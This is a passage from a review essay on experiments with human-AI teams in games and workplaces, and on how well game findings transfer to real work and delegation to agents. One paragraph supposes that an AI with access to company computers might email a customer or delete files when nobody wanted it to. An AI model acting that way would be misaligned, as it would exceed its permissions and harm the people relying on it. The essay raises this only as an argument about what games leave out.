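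If players' individual scores added up, replacing a person with the AI would have raised a pair's total from 12.8 to 13.9 ingredients a round. Instead, the total fell by about half an ingredient on average, 1.6 below the prediction. DeepMind's method of adding up players' ratings could not detect such an effect in its Capture the Flag tournament. The Super Mario experiment measured everyone's skill separately beforehand, which made a bad fit between teammates much easier to detect.

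Part of the loss may come from having to get used to any new partner. An earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* describes introducing new human players as well as automated ones. Kogut said that the AI had an additional effect, because neighbouring all-human pairs also collected less after it arrived. Those pairs still had the same members, but they had to share the space with a player whose movements they couldn't predict.

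Columbia Business School, where Kogut works, reports that people anticipated each other's movements less well and collided more often after the AI joined. They also distrusted it. In the interview, Kogut said that 84% preferred to play with their human teammates, even though the whole team received a bonus for doing well. Kogut thinks people tried less hard because their teams were less sociable, but the collisions could have lowered the scores even if effort stayed the same.

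The loss was concentrated among less skilled players. Highly skilled pairs collected slightly more with the AI than without it, perhaps because they had attention to spare for its movements. Experiments with beginners may therefore not predict how professionals will react. The result also limits any general claim that a stronger AI makes a worse teammate, since the effect here depended on who the other teammate was and how long they had played together.

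### Procter & Gamble and other field experiments

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua also worked on *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment in which adding AI had a much better result. In 2024, professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real products and other business problems. The analysis covered 791 participants, who worked either alone or in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. After an hour of training, half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use a program based on the language model GPT-4.

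Experts who didn't know how the participants had worked rated each proposal from 1 to 10. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, the other groups scored higher by these numbers of standard deviations:

| Who developed the proposal | Difference in quality |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

The first two rows allow the same comparison as in Super Mario, between a pair of people and one person with an AI. At Procter & Gamble, the person with an AI did 0.13 standard deviations better than the pair. The margin of error is about 0.22, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the person with an AI did much worse.

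Adding the AI to an existing pair raised quality by 0.15, which could also be chance. Once a person had the AI, adding a human colleague raised quality by only 0.02. If the benefits of a colleague and an AI had added up, pairs with AI would have gained 0.62 instead of 0.39. The shortfall of 0.23 suggests that the AI and the colleague partly did the same job, but its margin of error is roughly 0.32, so the benefits may in fact add up.

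The AI seems to have supplied some of the missing colleague's knowledge. Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. People using AI also reported more positive feelings, the opposite of the reaction in Super Mario.

At least three differences could explain why one experiment found a loss and the other didn't. GPT-4 answered when asked, and the person could ignore the answer, whereas the Super Mario AI constantly moved around in the same small space as its partner. The Super Mario pairs had also practised together for six rounds before losing a member, while the Procter & Gamble pairs met for the experiment and had no routine to lose. Finally, GPT-4 could provide information its partner lacked, while the Super Mario AI only did the same job faster.

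If timing is the main reason, findings from Rocket League should apply better to surgical robots and shared vehicles than to office software. If the main reason is the loss of a familiar partner, the same effect should appear in offices when a company replaces someone in a long-standing team. The Procter & Gamble experiment could not detect that effect. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) notes that research on AI teammates often uses groups of strangers, so this explanation has had little testing.

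*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes another field experiment, at the Chinese company Alibaba, involving 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, and dealt with the rest themselves. As in RoboFlag, each person divided their attention between an automated system and work they did by hand. Workers earned the same for a suitable chat whether the AI or a person handled it, which gave them a financial reason to let the AI continue that RoboFlag's participants may not have had.

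*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. that varied people's habits instead of the AI, in line with Flathmann and McNeese's argument that designers should plan for people adapting to AI. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot. Some pairs had to use it together, following a fixed procedure, while others worked as they liked. In a second task, people from the pairs with the procedure received training that presented the AI as a "thought partner", and the others received ordinary technical training. Because the same people received both the procedure and the partnership training, any difference in the second task could come from either.

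Participants in the three field experiments were never told that an AI was human or that a human was an AI, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of what the software does. The experiments also ran for a day or a few weeks, too short to show how colleagues and an AI change each other's habits over years.

### Which findings recur

In the table, "repeated" means that an experiment found an effect in the same direction, though perhaps for a different reason. "Not tested" means only that the experiments in this section didn't test for the effect. The Super Mario experiment appears with the workplaces because its designers built it as a model of a firm.

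The evidence that people and AI adapt to each other is less complete than the table may suggest. People's Hanabi scores rose between their first and second sets of games, and the Super Mario pairs recovered within six rounds. The target-catching agents and the new Overcooked agent responded to what their partners were doing. But no experiment measured how much of a team's improvement came from the person and how much from the AI, and none let an AI keep learning from the same partner over many sessions.

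| Finding from team games | Robots | Other shared tasks | Workplaces and Super Mario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more skilled AI is not always a better partner | Not tested with people | Repeated for preference in target catching | Repeated in Super Mario, but contradicted among highly skilled pairs |
| Believing that a teammate is an AI changes behaviour | Not tested | Repeated in the spacecraft task, with different people and a different third player in each group | Not tested separately from what the AI does |
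| People adapt to an AI teammate | Not tested | Repeated in Hanabi; little change in herding | Repeated in Super Mario |
| People prefer an AI that takes account of what they are doing | Not tested | Repeated in target catching | Not tested |
| Learned agents outperform rule-based ones | Contradicted by the 2023 robot boats | No clear difference in Hanabi scores with people in 2021 | Not tested |
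| People improve when the AI gradually does less | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

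## Where the comparison with real collaboration fails

Few findings from team games have been repeated in workplaces. Hughes and Habli point out that researchers use "human-AI team" for groups whose members depend on each other in very different ways, so two studies of such teams may have little in common, and results from a game may not hold in a workplace.

### Two kinds of team

Hughes and Habli classified their 54 experiments using a scheme that psychologists had made for human teams. Four of the scheme's dimensions determined a team's type.

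*Interdependence* has the same four levels as the workplace scale described earlier: pooled, sequential, reciprocal and intensive. In intensive work, everyone deals with everyone else. *Roles* are functional if the members have different expertise and can't swap, and divisional if each member could do any part of the job. *Leadership* may stay with one member, pass from one to another, be shared by several at once, or belong to a manager outside the team. *Communication* may run up and down a hierarchy (a chain), go through one central member (a hub and wheel), or flow freely (a star).

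These options allow 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 96 combinations. The 54 experiments used only 15 of them, and five combinations account for 42 experiments. The most common, with 18 experiments, is the "AI assistant", which advises a person who decides. Of the three Rocket League experiments, the two with one person and one AI belong to a type that Hughes and Habli call "paired equanimity":

| | AI assistant | Rocket League, one person and one AI |
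|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Sequential: the AI recommends, then the person decides | Reciprocal: the partners pass the ball back and forth |
| Roles | Functional: only the person may decide | Divisional: both do the same job |
| Leadership | The person leads throughout | Both lead |
| Communication | Chain | Star |
| Experiments of this type | 18 | 4 |

The third Rocket League experiment had three cars on a team, which makes the interdependence intensive but leaves the rest of the right-hand column unchanged. The two types in the table differ on every dimension, and Hughes and Habli conclude that findings are unlikely to transfer between them. For example, a finding about how partners share leadership in Rocket League is of little use to a team in which one person always decides.

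The way people and AI collaborate in a game can be closer to their collaboration in work software than in another game. Defend the Pass, in which a person places an AI that then fights monsters, involves the same type of collaboration as software that helps people classify photographs. Hanabi has its own combination of features, which differs from Rocket League's in interdependence and leadership. A finding from Rocket League might therefore fail to hold in another game, as well as in an office.

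Hughes and Habli compared the structures of teams, not their results, so they haven't shown that any particular finding fails to transfer. Hughes alone assigned the categories, and another reader might have classified some teams differently. It is more useful to ask which features of the team a finding depends on. People probably felt more workload beside a very active AI car because both cars could go for the same ball. That explanation depends on the roles being interchangeable, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from an adviser. People's readiness to blame a teammate they believe is artificial requires only a shared failure, so it could well appear in both kinds of team.

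### A score that everyone accepts

Both partners in a match know what counts as success, and the game shows whether they achieved it. People at work often disagree about their goals or discover them only halfway through. Laboratory research in general neglects this problem. None of the 54 experiments involved negotiation, in which team members with conflicting aims have to reach an agreement.

Fixed scoring rules can still leave players with hard choices. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), sixty people each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an AI, for four rounds of four minutes. They earned 10 points for identifying a target and 5 for identifying its weapon, which required flying within the weapon's range. At the end of a round they also received 70 points for each remaining unit of health and, if they had identified everything, 15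 for each second left on the clock. Cautious players who left all the dangerous work to the AI typically scored about 1,300, with 600 from the targets and 700 from full health. The best players took some of the risk themselves and also earned the time bonus.

Two people could accept these rules and still argue about how much damage to risk, but the rules set the value of a unit of health at four and two-thirds seconds. Nobody gives a hospital team an exchange rate between speed and safety, and working one out may be the hardest part of the job.

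### Equals with nobody in charge

Neither partner in Rocket League can give the other an order or overrule a bad decision. In the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, the person's job included managing others in 20 cases, and the AI's did in only two. Asiala and colleagues noted a similar shortcoming in a sushi-making testbed, where the person and the robot had nearly the same role.

A short game can easily give the person authority over the AI, though. Bowers and colleagues let the person leave the AI aircraft on automatic, tell it what to look for and where, or direct it to exact points on the map. All groups spent more than 70% of the time on the middle option. Some people never sent a command. Seven others micromanaged the AI so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often took heavy damage or even failed the round. This problem with being in charge could not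 have appeared in Rocket League.

The risks were also unequal. The AI's aircraft could withstand more damage, and losing it deducted 300 points, compared with 400 for losing the person's. This gave participants a reason to put the AI in danger, which they wouldn't have in a team of identical cars. Those who had read a six-page description of the AI, or had practised with it, were more likely to send it after the weapons.

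Real authority involves more than a set of commands. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as deciding who does what while also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. A player who loses an AI aircraft loses points, but doesn't have to explain the decision to a superior or a court.

### Teams that last a few minutes

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) distinguishes how closely two partners' actions depend on each other at a given moment from how long the partners cooperate. Its Hanabi players depended on each other at every move but played only two games with each partner. Rocket League and Capture the Flag experiments are similar, with close dependence during play but short partnerships. Professional EA Sports FC players are an exception because they spend whole seasons with their computer-controlled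 footballers.

Short encounters can still produce strong effects. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), groups of people and AIs worked together over text for ten minutes. AI members designed to be contrarian disrupted the groups almost at once, even when people mistook them for humans. Some real teams are also short-lived, such as an emergency crew formed for one call.

An early effect may not last, however. In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, people who had learned about the AI beforehand played differently from those who hadn't, mainly in the first two rounds. By the last two, the groups' strategies had become more alike. An experimenter who stopped after eight minutes would have overestimated how much the preparation mattered.

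The way people rely on an AI could also change as they work with it for longer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question-answering games, suggests that people might become overconfident in an AI after good experiences, or might learn to judge better when to rely on it. Researchers can't tell from a single match which will happen.

### Does anything depend on the result?

People may rely on an AI less readily at work than in these games, because a deleted file or a wrong dose can't always be undone. In Rocket League, the cars return to their starting positions after a goal, and in Capture the Flag, a tagged player is back in the match within seconds.

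The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus makes a general version of this objection in *On the Internet*. He argues that a serious commitment makes people vulnerable because the cause they have taken up may fail. A game captures the imagination for a while in a limited domain, but its risks are imaginary and have no long-term consequences, so games "cannot simulate serious commitments in the real world". Dreyfus accepts that a simulation can teach skills if people are involved enough to feel that they are taking risks.

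Professional e-sports are an obvious counterexample. Ekdahl and Ravn (2021), in *Social bodies in virtual worlds*, studied professionals who play League of Legends and the shooter Counter-Strike. These players have obligations to teammates and fans, and many make their living from the game. Dreyfus (1996) himself maintains in *Kierkegaard on the Internet* that learners never get beyond competence unless the outcome matters to them and they accept the pain of failure. If he is right, the professionals' mastery is evidence that they have something at stake.

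This answer works for professionals but not for most experiments. Bowers and colleagues, for example, gave their best players a 25% bonus, which is far less than a livelihood. Even professionals mainly risk their own careers and their team's results, whereas a doctor who trusts a faulty AI may harm a patient who had no say in the matter. Larger prizes in Rocket League would not create that risk to a third party.

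The German philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs raises a related objection. Life resists and surprises people, whereas players expect a game's surprises because they occur within a "preset frame", a phrase *Both Physical and Virtual* quotes from him. Ekdahl and Ravn reply that human opponents keep inventing moves that even the game's designers did not foresee, which they call "virtual Fosbury flops" after the high jumper who began going over the bar backwards. Matches between people do contain real surprises, but an AI teammate can take only the actions that the controls allow, even if it plays in a way nobody expected. By contrast, an AI with access to a company's computers might email a customer or delete files when nobody wanted it to.

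These objections matter most for research on caution and responsibility, and much less for research on coordination. Pilots, for example, learn from flight simulators even though the simulators reset after a crash.

### Speed, silence and opponents

In Rocket League, an AI partner has no time to explain a move or get a person's approval before making it. Limiting the agent's reaction speed makes the contest fairer but doesn't leave time for a conversation. The agent can still explain its moves afterwards. The Minecraft testbed in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* uses a review after play to bring the person's and the AI's understanding closer together.

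Office software can also act too fast for people to follow. When an AI edits dozens of files in a few minutes, its supervisor has to check the work later. But unlike a Rocket League player, who can only watch the replay, the supervisor can stop the AI, examine what it has done and often restore an earlier version.

Most experiments in these games also involve little language, while much real collaboration consists of explaining, asking and objecting. *Beyond Partner Diversity* banned speech in its Overcooked games to imitate settings where communication is limited, so people had to infer their partners' intentions from their actions, as firefighters do when a radio fails. But an experiment without language can't show what happens when an AI misunderstands an instruction or follows it too literally.

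Most work has no opponent either. An opponent looks for a team's weak point and keeps attacking it, which exposes faults quickly but may make them seem more frequent and easier to learn than they would be at work. The question writers for *AI, Take the Wheel* similarly exploited known weaknesses of AI on purpose, and the paper cautions that failures in real settings may be less predictable. Researchers can remove the opponents, as in the Arma III experiment where a person and an AI collected boxes, but keeping them makes sense for research on security work.

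### Work that takes hours

In late 2026, people often give a language-model agent a task that takes hours, such as changing a large program, and look at the result when it has finished. This arrangement fits neither column of the table, because the agent does the work instead of giving advice, and the person sets the task and judges the outcome instead of playing alongside. Hughes and Habli searched only for papers from before April 2025, so even the most common type in their review may be a poor guide to how people use AI now.

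A person who gives work to an agent makes their most important decisions before the work starts. They choose what to delegate, describe it clearly enough for the agent to do it, and decide what the agent may access. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes rules for such permissions. Under these rules, agents inherit permissions and can pass them on to other agents, their authority may expire after a set time, and they can access only certain resources. In Rocket League, by contrast, every player has the same controls throughout the match and can't hand them over to anyone.

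The person must also decide how often to check. Suppose an agent makes serious errors at an average rate of λ per hour, and everything it does after an error is wasted until somebody notices. A check takes *c* hours and always finds the error. If the person checks every *h* hours, an error will on average have wasted about half an interval, so the time lost per hour of work is roughly

*c*/*h* + λ*h*/2,

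as long as errors are rare. The loss is smallest when *h* = √(2*c*/λ). With one error every four hours and checks that take five minutes, the best interval is about 49 minutes, and the team loses about 12 minutes of every hour. If errors become four times rarer, the best interval doubles to 98 minutes. Each error then wastes twice as much work, even though the total loss is smaller.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a five-minute match is too short to study this question. It would end long before the first check was due. It also can't show whether people notice an error hidden in several hours of work, whether they check less carefully after a run of successes, or whom their colleagues hold responsible when an error goes unnoticed.

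Researchers can use games to study some questions about delegation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 people and 16 AI agents took part in 24 games in which people could decide when to let an AI answer. The AI agents answered these text questions better than the human teams did, and people and AI together did better still. In some situations, people tended to rely on the AI too little. But a quiz question takes moments to answer, so the players soon learned whether they had been right to delegate. Delegation is much harder to learn when people discover mistakes only days later.

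### Blaming the wrong adviser

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a game around this harder case. The player commands five aircraft and tries to protect one aircraft carrier while attacking another. Once a minute, one AI recommends how many aircraft to send to defend, and another recommends how many to send to attack. The player then has 30 seconds to decide. A game lasts up to seven minutes, and each decision affects what the player can do later because each aircraft can fly only once, for at most two minutes.

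Twenty-six people each played six games. The timing of the defence affected the score most, and sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best. The defence AI recommended sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, the obvious correction was to stop following its advice about timing. Many people instead kept the same defensive strategy in the next game and delayed their attack, which the other AI advised on, even though the timing of the attack mattered less.

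Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, in which players corrected the wrong decision because delayed results made it hard to tell which one had caused the failure. Learning agents face a similar problem, called credit assignment, but a match between two cars with the same job doesn't raise it in this form. The game is short, but it has a person in charge, two advisers with different jobs and consequences that appear later.

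The evidence for blame is indirect. Parakh and Feigh asked players about their trust in each AI and about its mistakes, but did not analyse the answers. Someone might delay an attack to keep aircraft in reserve without blaming the attack AI. Every game also gave players some early feedback, through the running score on the screen, and some late feedback, so the experiment can't show that delay caused the misplaced corrections. Consecutive games always differed in difficulty, so players may have made some changes of strategy in response to the new game.

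A follow-up could hide the score in half the games, keep the difficulty constant and ask players which AI was at fault. The researchers could also measure who was right. Because a game can restart from a saved position, they could replay it many times with only one decision *d* changed. The cost of the original decision would be

cost(*d*) = E[final score with *d* changed] − E[final score with *d* unchanged].

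A game can be replayed many times with one decision changed to measure how much that decision mattered, but a hospital cannot repeat a bad night this way. Suppose a game ends on average at −4 points. If changing only the defence decision raises the average to +2, and changing only the attack decision raises it to −3, the defence decision lowered the average by six points and the attack decision by one. By this measure, a player who blames the attack AI is mistaken. The estimates would depend on how well a program imitated the person, since it would have to play the rest of each game in their place.

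### What a better testbed would add

A testbed should include some tasks that neither partner can do well alone. *CentaurEval* (2025), which tests people and AI agents programming together, makes this a design principle called "necessary collaboration". If a Capture the Flag agent can beat two people without help, its human partner has nothing essential to do. Researchers can check whether a task needs both partners by having each try it alone before they try it together.

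The partners also need a shared history, which a game could provide by keeping the same person and AI together for weeks and carrying damage, supplies and promises over from one session to the next. Players would then have a reason to protect a partner they will need tomorrow, and researchers could see whether trust recovers after a serious mistake. This would give up some of the easy repetition that makes games attractive, because 20 sessions would yield one history instead of 20 independent matches.

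Players should be able to grant, limit and take back authority. In a Capture the Flag game, for example, a person might let an AI spend the team's supplies for two minutes and later have to justify the decision to teammates who lost because of it. Players' goals should also partly conflict, so that they have something to negotiate. Researchers still need human players for this, because groups simulated by language models showed too little disagreement, tension and breakdown in coordination in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026). Such groups would give an AI few disputes to settle, so they would be a poor test of whether it can settle them.

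Some useful testbeds won't look like team sports. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) lets a person and an agent work on a shared task without taking turns, and other researchers can add their own tasks. It keeps the freedom to act at any moment that makes Rocket League interesting, but it has no opponents and doesn't require fast reflexes.

Hughes and Habli ask researchers to report, for any task, how many people and AIs are on the team, what each of them does and how the team is organised on each dimension. Readers can then see which differences a new testbed has removed. Adding every improvement at once would make its results hard to interpret. Researchers would learn more by running the same game with and without a commander, or with and without damage that lasts until the next session, and seeing which findings change.
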